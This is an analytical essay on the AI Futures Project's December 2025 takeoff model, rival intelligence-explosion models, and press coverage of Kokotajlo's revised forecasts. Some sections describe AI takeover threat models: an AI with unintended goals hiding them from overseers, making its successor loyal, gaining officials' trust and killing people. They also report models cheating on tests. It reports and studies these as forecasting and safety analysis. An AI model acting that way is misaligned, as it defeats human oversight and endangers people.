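The December SAR milestone is easier to reach than the AI 2027 milestone of the same name. The old SAR had to match a company's best researchers even if each of them had thirty copies working thirty times faster. The new one only has to match what the company's researchers could do if they were all as skilled as the best, and it can use 1% of the company's computing power.

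### From automated research to superintelligence

Stage 3 begins when AI does all the research and continues until AI approaches whatever limits there are to intelligence. The model tracks three milestones along the way.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher exceeds the median one |
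| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Do those jobs at a level that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional |

The group measures the gaps between researchers in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a population is. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR has to be nine above. In the model, a human researcher about three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and every further three standard deviations multiply taste by roughly 3.7 again. By that rule, a SIAR would have about fifty times the median researcher's taste (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7). No human is near that level, so nobody can check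 whether the rule holds there.

The model is also weak at predicting ability outside AI research. It tracks how well AI does AI research and then translates this into general ability, a step the group calls "very rough". An AI might be a superb AI researcher for some time before it matches the best experts in other fields, and the model has little basis for estimating how long.

### When the loop speeds itself up

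Better software improves AI's research taste, which speeds up research. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement in software takes more research than the last. If taste improves fast enough to outpace this difficulty, progress accelerates even when the company gets no new chips and no further gains from automated coding. The group calls this case a taste-only singularity, and the fastest takeoffs in the model usually depend on it.

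With Lifland's median settings, each tenfold gain in software efficiency takes a little longer than the one before, because AI's research taste doesn't improve quite enough to keep up with the extra research needed. For each gain, a company has to increase its accumulated research to about 2.07 times what it was, but the gain raises AI's research taste, and with it the speed of research, by a factor of only about 1.77.

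The group sums this up in a single number, b. AI R&D uplift is the group's new name for AI 2027's progress multiplier, and b is the length of each doubling of uplift divided by the length of the doubling before it. If b is below 1, the doublings get shorter and there is a taste-only singularity. If b is above 1, they get longer. The formula is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find and m measures how fast taste improves. They are the powers of ten behind the figures above: β is 0.315, because 10^0.315 is 2.07, and m is 0.248, because 10^0.248 is 1.77. Each doubling of uplift then takes 2^(β/m), or about 2.4, times as much new research as the one before. The company does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 1.2 times as long.

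Three estimates go into b:

- **The spread in human taste.** This is how much more value the top researchers at AI companies get from each experiment than the median ones do. The group relies mostly on surveys for it.
- **The speed at which AI's taste improves.** The group looked at other skills in which AI has already passed from ordinary to top human performance, and at how long that took. Together with the spread in human taste, this determines m.
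- **The rate at which ideas get harder to find.** On AXRP, Lifland said that the simulation starts in 2012 or 2015, as he recalled, and that the group sets β so that the model reproduces the progress made since then.

AI 2027's takeoff model had a b of about 0.7, based on one of its rough estimates of human-only research time, while the new model has a median b of 1.2. The old work had already estimated the spread in human taste, and the new estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, if anything, favours an explosion. The group therefore infers that most of the change in b comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

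A few doublings are enough to show how much b matters. Suppose that the first doubling of uplift takes six months.

| b | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 days | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 6 weeks | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 45 months | 13 years |

At a b of 0.7, an endless series of doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, though in practice intelligence would reach its limits first. The lowest b the formula allows is 0.5. At that value, ideas never get harder to find, so each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before and, because research is twice as fast, half as long. At a b of 1.2 there is no runaway, but five doublings still make uplift 32 times larger in under four years.

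These figures leave out growth in computing power and further gains from automated coding. The full model includes both, so for any given b, its takeoff is faster than the table shows. The group looked only briefly into why, and growth in computing power seemed to be the main reason.

The simulations also vary widely around the median. In 38% of them b is below 1, so the doublings get shorter, and in 17% it is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as in AI 2027. The median of 1.2 is not far from the dividing line of 1. If m were 27% higher and β stayed the same, b would be exactly 1. An error of that size seems entirely possible because m depends on surveys and on comparisons with other skills, so the median is only weak evidence against an explosion. For b to fall to AI 2027's 0.7, m would have to be about two and a half times as high.

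### The odds of a fast takeoff

With Lifland's settings, the new model gives a 38% probability that the transition from superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as fast as AI 2027's median. The old model gave this a 50% probability, by the definition of a median. The revision therefore lowered the chance of an AI 2027-style takeoff, but by much less than the change in the median b might suggest. The share of simulations in which b is below 1 is also 38%, but only by coincidence, since it concerns taste alone and the probability here covers the whole transition, with computing power still growing.

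The new model also gives less probability to very slow takeoffs. The old model didn't add chips, so once uplift started taking longer to double, nothing could shorten the doubling time again. In the new model, the company keeps adding chips, which speeds up the slow cases.

For the passage from automated coder to superintelligence, Lifland reported the model's odds alongside his own.

| Automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's forecast |
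|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Within three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland had two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts. First, the model leaves out the possibility that AI will automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This automation takes longer to have an effect than software improvements do, but he thought a year might be enough for it to make a substantial difference. It explains most of his larger adjustment, to the three-year figure, because it could bring superintelligence within three years even without a taste-only singularity. Second, he thought a company with a vast supply of AI labour would move into kinds of research that need less computing power, which the model doesn't account for.

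Lifland had moved his timelines later to account for unknown mistakes in the model. He thought such mistakes probably made its takeoff too fast as well, but he saw stronger reasons to expect a faster takeoff than the model's. In the January clarification from the AI Futures Project, his median for the automated coder is about a year and a half later than the model's and his median for TED-AI is a year and a half earlier, so his two dates are about three years closer together than the model's.

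On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years for getting from automated coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years, or perhaps a bit more. He thought slow takeoffs were plausible but harder to analyse, and less pressing because people would have time to respond.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden had studied the same feedback loop a few months earlier in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which starts from the moment AI fully automates AI research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. They hold computing power constant, so all further progress has to come from software.

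That company has 900 times as much research labour as before, but its progress speeds up by far less. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, thirty times as many researchers speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think thirty times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

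Davidson and Houlden use r for the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. A software doubling is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, whereas in the AI Futures Model it accelerates if b is below 1. To estimate r, Davidson and Houlden started with computer vision data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and adjusted it step by step.

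| Step in the estimate | r |
|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run count too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI automates the research | 1.2 |

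Adjustments almost triple the estimate of r and then cut the result by more than two thirds, leaving it just above the dividing line of 1. With adjustments this large, the data don't establish whether the true value is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60%, compared with the AI Futures Model's 38% for a taste-only singularity. The AI Futures group converts r to b using 2^(1/r − 1), so an r of 1.2 becomes a b of about 0.89. The two medians fall on opposite sides of 1, but each is well within the other model's range.

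Davidson and Houlden also used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits. A lifetime of human learning takes perhaps 10^24 calculations, and they guessed that training the first AI to automate research might take 10^28. The brain is probably far from the best possible learner, since it gets little data for its size and spends much of its time on things irrelevant to any one job. They concluded that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. In their model, r declines steadily as software approaches this ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress begins to slow.

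In Davidson and Houlden's median case, most of the speedup comes at the start. Software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI automates the research, speeds up slightly more for a while, and then slows down. Even so, they give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 40% chance that it would happen within four months. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, to ChatGPT. They give only about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Their view falls between those of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms, and Nick Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible.

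Davidson and Houlden gave, by a rough calculation, about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. The December model gives 38% on a slightly different measure. One would expect its figure to be higher because it lets computing power grow.

The AI Futures Project prefers its own method because it expects research taste to drive any intelligence explosion and finds it unnatural to measure better ideas in extra parallel workers. Its model also covers the years before full automation, so it can calculate how many of the easy improvements have already been made by then. Davidson and Houlden had to adjust for this by hand. When they instead simulated a gradual build-up, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, though they think the rise comes from that version's more favourable settings.

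### Fast progress without a runaway loop

A simpler model suggests that a fizzle might not change much in the long run. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published it in February 2026 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has 8 settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and AI never automates quite all of the work, so nothing like a taste-only singularity can happen in it.

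In this model, automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies the effect of human labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. But research also depends on computing power, and Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight. With his settings, a hundredfold gain in labour speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 to 5.

In most simulations, research output still rises to between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, and AI software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient. More of the extra output comes from growth in computing power than from growth in labour. So even if AI's research taste never sets off an intelligence explosion, AI could change radically within a decade, as long as companies keep adding chips at roughly the rate Kwa assumes.

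The exact figures deserve little weight. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes the settings as educated guesses. Testing it against the past is hard because AI had automated very little research before 2025. He also presents it as a model of timelines, not takeoff. Takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if AI with superhuman research taste makes research far more efficient.

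### How far Kokotajlo trusted the takeoff forecasts

Kokotajlo thought the AI Futures Model was the best existing model of the intelligence explosion, but he didn't trust it very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff speeds. He called the explosion "a very poorly understood phenomenon" that few people had studied. For his own forecast, he took the model's output with his settings and, like Lifland, moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He said he had "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution.

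He was unsure about the model's link between early dates and fast takeoffs. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than AI 2027's model did, about twice the share among all simulations. One reason is that some settings increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder. The group also assumed that AI's taste tends to improve quickly when its coding does. In this model, a fast takeoff is more likely if AI 2027's dates are right, so the whole story is more likely than the separate odds of its parts might suggest.

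Kokotajlo partly suspected the opposite, that a later intelligence explosion might be faster. If automation takes longer to arrive, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods that work will probably use it inefficiently. That would leave a lot of room for rapid improvement once AI is doing the research.

He also wanted to reconsider what limits the speed of research. The model assumes the limit is computing power for experiments, but some work has to be done in sequence and takes time no matter how many chips a company has. For now, he thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular setting, and he didn't expect much evidence either way in the coming year.

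## December 2025: what the update says and does not say about takeover

The AI Futures Model stops at superintelligence, so it covers only part of the AI 2027 story. In the race ending, AI takes over because it has goals of its own, its overseers can't prove that it does, and officials have come to depend on it. In its December update, the AI Futures Project forecast none of these conditions and gave no date or probability for an AI takeover or human extinction.

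| Step in the race ending | Treatment in the December update |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding | Forecast date |
| AI automates AI research | Forecast date |
| AI becomes superintelligent | Forecast date, with odds on how quickly it follows |
| AI acquires goals that its developers did not intend | None |
| Overseers suspect this but cannot prove it | None |
| AI makes its successor loyal to itself | None |
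| Officials hand AI more and more power | None |
| Robots make AI independent of humans | Outside the model; Lifland allows for an automated economy only because it could speed up AI progress |
| AI takes control | None |
| AI kills almost everyone | None |

All the milestones in the model are levels of ability. An AI counts as superintelligent if it can do almost any remote job far better than the best human, whether it is loyal or waiting for a chance to seize power. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would therefore not be enough to predict whether it will take over. In AI 2027, the two endings reach superintelligence only four months apart, yet almost everyone dies in one and humanity spreads into space in the other.

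The April 2025 forecasts did not date a takeover either. As the AI Futures Project describes them, the old timelines model forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, and the old takeoff model covered a series of capability milestones from there to superintelligence. The loss of control at the end of 2027 and the killing in 2030 appear only in the story. When the group compared its new work with its old in December, it compared dates for the same milestones. The takeover is missing from the December model because the model and the April story differ in scope, so its absence is not a retraction.

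The physical steps in the story rest on separate guesswork. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he and his co-authors started from how fast American factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. They then guessed that superintelligent managers could transform an economy about five times faster. He argued that the best industrialists are far quicker than merely good ones, which suggests that nobody is close to the limit. This is weak support for a particular number, because differences between human managers don't show how much faster anyone could pour concrete or install machines. Kokotajlo answered such worries by saying that the wartime examples already include ordinary bottlenecks.

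### Why the group had no model of alignment

Lifland had thought about how to build one. On AXRP he described a very simple version, in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company uses for alignment, relative to what it would use for going at full speed, and on how well its leaders make decisions. A fuller version would simulate the company's progress step by step. At each step the AI would have certain goals, tests might reveal them, and the company would respond by retraining the AI, changing its methods or slowing down.

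Every step needs an estimate of how likely training is to produce an AI with the wrong goals. Lifland had no good way to make that estimate, and he doubted that the simulation would be much use without it. METR's time horizon gives timeline forecasters an imperfect trend to extend, but nobody has a comparable measure of alignment.

In the September interview, Kokotajlo said he was watching whether AI models kept reasoning in English, and that every year they did so was good news. Some models had already begun to cheat on their tests and write out their plans to do so. He said AI 2027 had predicted this for 2026 or 2027, and that its early arrival might help because researchers would have longer to work on the problem. He also wanted to know whether AIs were aiming only to score well on the current task or had longer-term goals, which would be much more dangerous.

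In the December update he again listed what he would be looking for, and this time the list included benchmark trends, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. He said the list was far from complete. The items on it help forecast what AI will be able to do, but almost none would help him judge whether AI was becoming safer.

### "The same sequence of events"

Kokotajlo wrote in the update that his intuitive sense of the next few years was "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps taking a year or two longer. This is the strongest sign that he still believed in the AI 2027 story. The one example he gave of "various other minor differences" was that he didn't expect any company to have as big a lead as OpenBrain.

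Kokotajlo's sentence sums up a passage about whether present methods can automate AI research, despite AI's need for so much training data and its inability to learn on the job. He was answering a question about timelines, and he did not apply the delay of a year or two to the whole race ending. Doing so would put the loss of control at the end of 2028 or 2029 and the killing in 2031 or 2032, which is more than his sentence commits him to. The words "the next few years" also fit the story's events of 2026 and 2027 better than those of 2030. AI 2027's two endings are identical until the committee votes on Agent-4, so someone could expect the same sequence up to that vote and remain unsure what comes next.

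He had also largely set that intuition aside in favour of the model. His median for AGI was December 2030, about three years after OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the story, so his considered forecast was later than the sentence suggests.

In the September interview, Kokotajlo described more fully the order he had in mind. Companies automate AI research first, before law or most other work. The automated researchers then make the breakthroughs that current AI lacks, and superintelligence follows while most people are still doing their usual jobs. Robots come last, because the physical world becomes the main constraint only after superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo expected companies and governments to want robots in any case, to make money, repair roads and compete with China, so this whole sequence could happen with AI that does as it is told. His belief that it would end badly was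 separate, and he expressed it elsewhere.

The smaller lead probably makes little difference to the dates, but it could matter a lot for a takeover. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can stop because it has a lead to use up, and a company with rivals close behind would find it harder to stop. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even with OpenBrain's lead, this ending shows humanity "getting quite lucky".

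Close competition makes it harder to slow down, but it may also make it harder for any one AI to take over. The race ending relies on one AI winning over one company and then the government. Filan suggested to Lifland on AXRP that if three companies were equally advanced, an AI that captured one of them might influence only a third of the government. Lifland thought officials would probably end up trusting a single company's AI anyway, though he wasn't sure. If all the companies' AIs were misaligned, he thought they could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were. If the rival AIs were aligned, people could use them to watch for rogue ones.

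The AI Futures Project continued to publish on AI takeover, posting Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on its blog eleven days after the update.

### Later dates and lower risk

Even if the authors' view of superintelligence had not changed at all, their later dates would lower the risk of a takeover by any particular year. Let F(T) be the probability that superintelligence has arrived by year T, and let q be the probability that AI takes over if superintelligence arrives. If takeover follows soon after superintelligence, as it does in the race ending, then

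risk of takeover by year T ≈ q × F(T)

Suppose that q is 0.5 and a forecaster lowers F(2030) from 0.5 to 0.3 (all numbers in this example are invented). The risk of a takeover by 2030 falls from 25% to 15%, even though the forecaster still thinks superintelligence is just as dangerous. If the forecaster's estimate that superintelligence will eventually arrive stays at 90%, the long-run risk stays at 45%.

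But q could change with more time, because researchers might learn to align AI and governments might learn to regulate it. The authors made this case for delay in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported their argument that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Suppose q is 0.5 if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and 0.3 if it arrives later.

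| Invented case | Takeover by 2030 | Takeover eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier dates, q always 0.5 | 25% | 45% |
| Later dates, q always 0.5 | 15% | 45% |
| Earlier dates, q falls to 0.3 after 2030 | 25% | 37% |
| Later dates, q falls to 0.3 after 2030 | 15% | 33% |

In the last two rows, the later dates do reduce the long-run risk by four percentage points, because superintelligence is more likely to arrive in the safer period. All of that reduction depends on people using the time well. The December revision mostly corrected mistakes in the group's old model and did not itself delay superintelligence. Forecasters now expect more time for preparation, although no more preparation has been done.

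Kokotajlo's later remarks suggest that how much a few extra years could help depends on when they come. In highlights from his second 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026, he explained why he thought a few months would not be enough to solve alignment (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide the problem until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on trial and error. They will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. Safety measures also have drawbacks, including delays.

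Kokotajlo thought that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He was more hopeful if people spent the decade first building trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, then having a billion of them work on the problem at a hundred times human speed. If he is right, extra time is most useful once AI can do much of the work. The December revision mainly added time before that point, by moving automated coding three to five years later. Those years could still be useful for other work, such as developing devices that let rival countries check what each other's AI chips are doing. In September 2025 Kokotajlo had wanted much more research into these devices, because no agreement to slow down would last without them.

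Waiting can also add to the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes the danger of using a powerful AI, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. Safety research reduces both. A developer that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of ability, but it also spends more months at each level.

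With Gan's numbers, the benefit of a pause far outweighs the downside. An 18-month takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers this to 40%. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the chance falls to 6% if companies coordinate to stretch takeoff over 69 months.

These figures are less independent than they look, because Gan took both the 75% and the 40% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. In that example, 40% is the estimate for a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan then chose a rate of safety learning that made a year's pause produce the same 40%. The model therefore shows what follows if a year's pause helps that much, but it can't be evidence that a pause would.

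Delay could even raise q if companies keep accumulating chips. In the July interview, Kokotajlo warned that if a pause broke down, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and everything would happen faster.

The update may have lowered q slightly in a different way, because it cut the chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median from 50% to 38%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that q is 0.6 in those fast takeoffs and 0.4 in slower ones, where people have more time to notice a problem and respond. The overall q then falls from 0.50 to about 0.48. This revision alone would lower q a lot only for someone who thinks slower takeoffs are far safer.

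### The authors' odds of a bad outcome

The AI Futures Project did not give revised odds of catastrophe in its December update or in its January clarification, which compares the old and new forecasts milestone by milestone. Some of the authors have given odds at other times, mostly in interviews, but they were answering different questions.

| Date | Whose estimate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
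| While writing AI 2027 | Many of the authors | Would a misaligned AI kill all humans? | Close to 50% |
| 9 September 2025 | Kokotajlo | Will the world end up in one of the good outcomes? | 25–30% |
| 27–28 July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Would AIs turn on humans under current conditions? | More likely than not |
| 27–28 July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Would there be a total catastrophe even with the group's plan for delay? | About 15% |
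| 5 August 2026 | The group's worked example | Would a full-speed takeoff end in catastrophe? | 75% |
| August 2026 (recorded earlier) | Lifland | Would a misaligned AI kill all humans? | Less than 50% |

In a September interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo about the chance of "one of the good sets of worlds". He answered "Like 30% or so, 25%", and added that nobody should take the number very seriously because he had no detailed model behind it. Her question in the transcript is broader than her written summary of the episode, where she attaches the number to a future with international coordination, verified agreements and a democratic process for choosing AI's values.

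The 70% to 75% that remains after subtracting his answer from 100% includes bad outcomes other than an AI takeover. In the same interview, he described a future he found terrifying, in which alignment succeeds and a chief executive, or some other very small group, decides what the AIs will value. He did not say how he divided the bad outcomes between obedient AI in the wrong hands and AI that obeys nobody.

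The plan in the July figures is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors gave something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thought alignment was probably solvable under that plan, but that his overall view was "we are not going to solve these problems in time". So he very probably still believed in the danger in December. This doesn't show whether his q had risen or fallen slightly, because the September question covered every kind of good outcome, while the July one assumed that current conditions would continue.

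### Takeover without extinction

Kokotajlo used to forecast the loss of control directly. In November 2020 he gave "something like 50% chance that the point of no return will happen by 2030", according to the AI Futures Project's January clarification. The group lists this among his AGI forecasts as a median of 2030, which treats AGI and the point of no return as arriving at about the same time. In AI 2027, extinction comes more than two years after humans lose control, and many of its authors thought a misaligned AI was about as likely to leave some people alive as to kill everyone.

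Lifland, who thought extinction less likely than not, argued mainly that a superintelligence could keep people alive with very little sacrifice. Doing so would slow the industrial build-up slightly, and the AI could move everyone to somewhere like Antarctica while it used the rest of the planet. An AI that cared about humans even a tiny amount might think this worth doing. Lifland also mentioned a stranger reason, acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. An AI might spare people as its side of such a trade with distant aliens who care about humans. He suggested that an AI might kill people because their bodies were a nuisance or posed a small risk, but that even then it might scan their brains after killing them.

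The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources assumes the AI has some reason to keep them alive. Without one, even a slight inconvenience would be reason enough not to. In the race ending, Consensus-1 kills people because they occupy some of the last places where it could expand.

The chance of extinction can be much lower than the chance of takeover. In the invented example above, where q stays at 0.5, the long-run chance of a takeover is 45%. If an AI that takes over has a 40% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 18%. The remaining 27% is the chance that people survive a takeover but have no control over what happens to them. Even if Lifland's argument is right, they might not live well.

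Filan gave another reason people might survive, crediting it to an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. If many AIs with different goals trade with one another and with humans, they will need something like property rights. An AI that killed people and took their property because they were obsolete would set a precedent that more advanced AIs might later apply to it. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, and an AI that had reached them would never face a smarter successor. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take a very long time.

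## January 2026: the press reports and the "last technology" warning

Newspapers covered the December update in the first week of January 2026, mostly as news about the end of humanity. The Guardian's 6 January report, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and noted that the update gave no date for AI destroying humanity. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) repeated these figures a day later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave much the same account, with no date for AI dominating humanity.

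Kokotajlo's forecasts were news partly because people in power seemed to be paying attention to them. TechCentral.ie mentioned that US Vice President JD Vance had appeared to refer to Kokotajlo's work when discussing competition with China.

The reports were right that the update had no takeover date, but the April forecasts had none either. Only the story gave one. Several headlines still implied that someone had revised such a date. eWeek described Kokotajlo as rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". According to Inc's headline, he predicted the end of humanity in 2027, three years before it happens in AI 2027. TechCentral.ie put it too late, in the mid-2030s, perhaps by misreading "mid-2030". The Independent described the delay as about three years, although by its own figures superintelligence had moved from 2027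 to 2034.

These slips matter less than what the coverage left out about the intelligence explosion. eWeek wrote that autonomous coding would trigger one, and TechCentral.ie described the explosion in AI 2027 and then said only that it would start later. Readers of either article would have concluded that the same explosion would come a few years later, but the AI Futures Project had also become less sure that it would be so fast. Later that month, the group said that takeoff is "at least as important to forecast" as timelines and gets far less attention.

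### Who gave the warning

The "last technology" warning came from Fazl Barez, a senior research fellow at the University of Oxford who works on AI safety and governance. Barez did not help write AI 2027. He told The Independent that he disagreed with the forecast's dates, though he thought it had started important discussions about reducing the risks. The newspaper's full headline has an expert giving the warning "in 'doom timeline'", as if it were part of the forecast, and the first expert the article names is Kokotajlo. UNILAD Tech's headline wrongly credited the warning to the expert who had published the timeline.

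Barez said that if nobody works out how to align AI and make it safe, it "could potentially be the last technology humanity ever builds", and that no expert really disagrees with that. The headline kept the word "could" but left out the condition. He called it "an open question" how far away this outcome was and how likely it was, and he gave no date for superintelligence and no probability that it would end badly.

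Barez's claim that experts agree is hard to check, but it is modest, because it concerns only what might happen if safety research fails. The same article quotes Gary Marcus dismissing AI 2027 as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", but someone could agree with Marcus about the story and still accept what Barez said.

Wrongly crediting Barez's warning to Kokotajlo changes its value as evidence. From Kokotajlo, it would be another warning from someone already known for them, made just as his predicted dates were slipping. Barez rejected those dates but still thought the danger was serious, which suggests that the worry does not depend on AI 2027 being right about timing. The misattribution also made it look as though Kokotajlo had responded to his own delay by describing the danger in stronger terms.

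The phrase could refer to human extinction or to a world in which people survive but leave all the building to AI. Barez's main worry was closer to the second. He called it the "gradual disempowerment of humanity", meaning that people lose the ability to think and act for themselves as they rely more on AI. For example, someone today might ask an AI to draft an email, but later the AI might write it according to its own values, send it, and watch the inbox for the reply.

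Barez's version requires no scheming AI and no particular turning point, whereas in the AI 2027 story a scheming AI deliberately wins the trust of officials and the turning point comes within months. The two overlap where officials come to depend on AI advice. Barez's version could also begin well before superintelligence, because people could become dependent on much weaker systems. Moving the forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034 would therefore do little to postpone it.

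Barez also thought that AI's abilities were improving much faster than the measures meant to keep it safe. On this view, as in the group's own case for delay, the value of extra years depends on how people use them. He wanted developers to aim for technology that serves people's purposes without replacing people.

### What Kokotajlo said himself

In November, Kokotajlo posted on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." The Independent later presented this remark as his explanation of the December revision, and eWeek placed it in the same context. The post begins with "Yep!", so he seems to have been agreeing with somebody.

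The group had intermediate results from its new model by then, and Lifland had already changed his forecast because of them, so the November post and the December update are not entirely separate. But the quotation misleadingly attributes the revision to the pace of events, when most of the model's five-year shift came from correcting mistakes in the old model. eWeek also reported him as saying that 2027 had been a central estimate, but his post said the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

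He replied most fully to the coverage on 27 January, in the clarification he wrote with Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead. They list two beliefs that they held in April 2025 and still held. The first is that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built, possibly soon, so people should prepare for that possibility. The second is that the timing is highly uncertain, and the AI Futures Project "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

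The first belief combines an unqualified prediction that superintelligence will come at some point with a much weaker one about when. The call to prepare rests only on the chance that it comes soon, so moving a median forecast from 2028 to 2030 changes the case for preparation very little. The passage doesn't describe what would happen to an unprepared world.

In early 2026, Clara Collier interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk and went through his 2021 essay with him year by year (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). She told him that the essay's accuracy made her uneasy, because she found AI 2027 frightening and parts of its second half implausible. Asked how much the earlier success should make her trust the later story, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

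He reasoned that AI 2027 covered fewer years than the 2021 essay but had to predict more technological change. The 2021 essay had to foresee the change from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing before they answer, and then to agents. AI 2027 adds large organisations of AI agents, AI that keeps learning on the job, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion. He accepted that each added speculation makes a story less probable. But he was critical of cautious forecasters in general, and said that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked".

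That record is evidence about Kokotajlo's judgement of what AI will be able to do. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, which the 2021 essay did not reach. The essay did make one prediction relevant to misalignment, that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, get confusing results and argue about them. Collier thought this had happened a lot in 2025. The race ending also relies on ambiguous evidence, but it requires people to keep misreading it when far more is at stake.

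Neither the 27 January post nor the Asterisk interview contains the "last technology" warning, and no other statement of his from that month is known to use those words. eWeek reported, without quoting him, that he thought the later dates left a narrow window for action. His estimates from September 2025 and July 2026 show that he took the danger seriously.

### How 2034 became Kokotajlo's forecast

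Most of the clarification concerns dates. The AI Futures Project found three kinds of error in the press reports. It said the Guardian and the Daily Mirror made all three, the Independent and the Washington Post made two each, and Inc made one.

It found that Inc, the Guardian and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied that Kokotajlo and colleagues had been confident about 2027. The group had added its front-page note six weeks before the Guardian's report.

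Reporters also took the old date from the group's mode and the new date from a run of the new model with every input set to its median. Comparing different kinds of number can produce an apparent delay even if nobody has changed their mind. In the earlier example of nine equally likely futures, a reporter who quoted the mode in April and the median in January would report a three-year delay. The Washington Post made a similar mistake when it compared the old mode with medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X.

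Finally, four of the newspapers presented the new date for superintelligence, 2034, as the view of Kokotajlo, the "leading AI expert." The date came from Lifland's settings, which the model's website used by default, although visitors could choose their own.

Lifland did not really hold this view either. His own median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, which puts the model's at about mid-2036.

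| Source of the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Single run with Lifland's median settings, as the newspapers reported it | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Median of many simulations with Lifland's settings | TED-AI | About mid-2036 |
| Lifland's own median | TED-AI | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo's own median | TED-AI | December 2030 |

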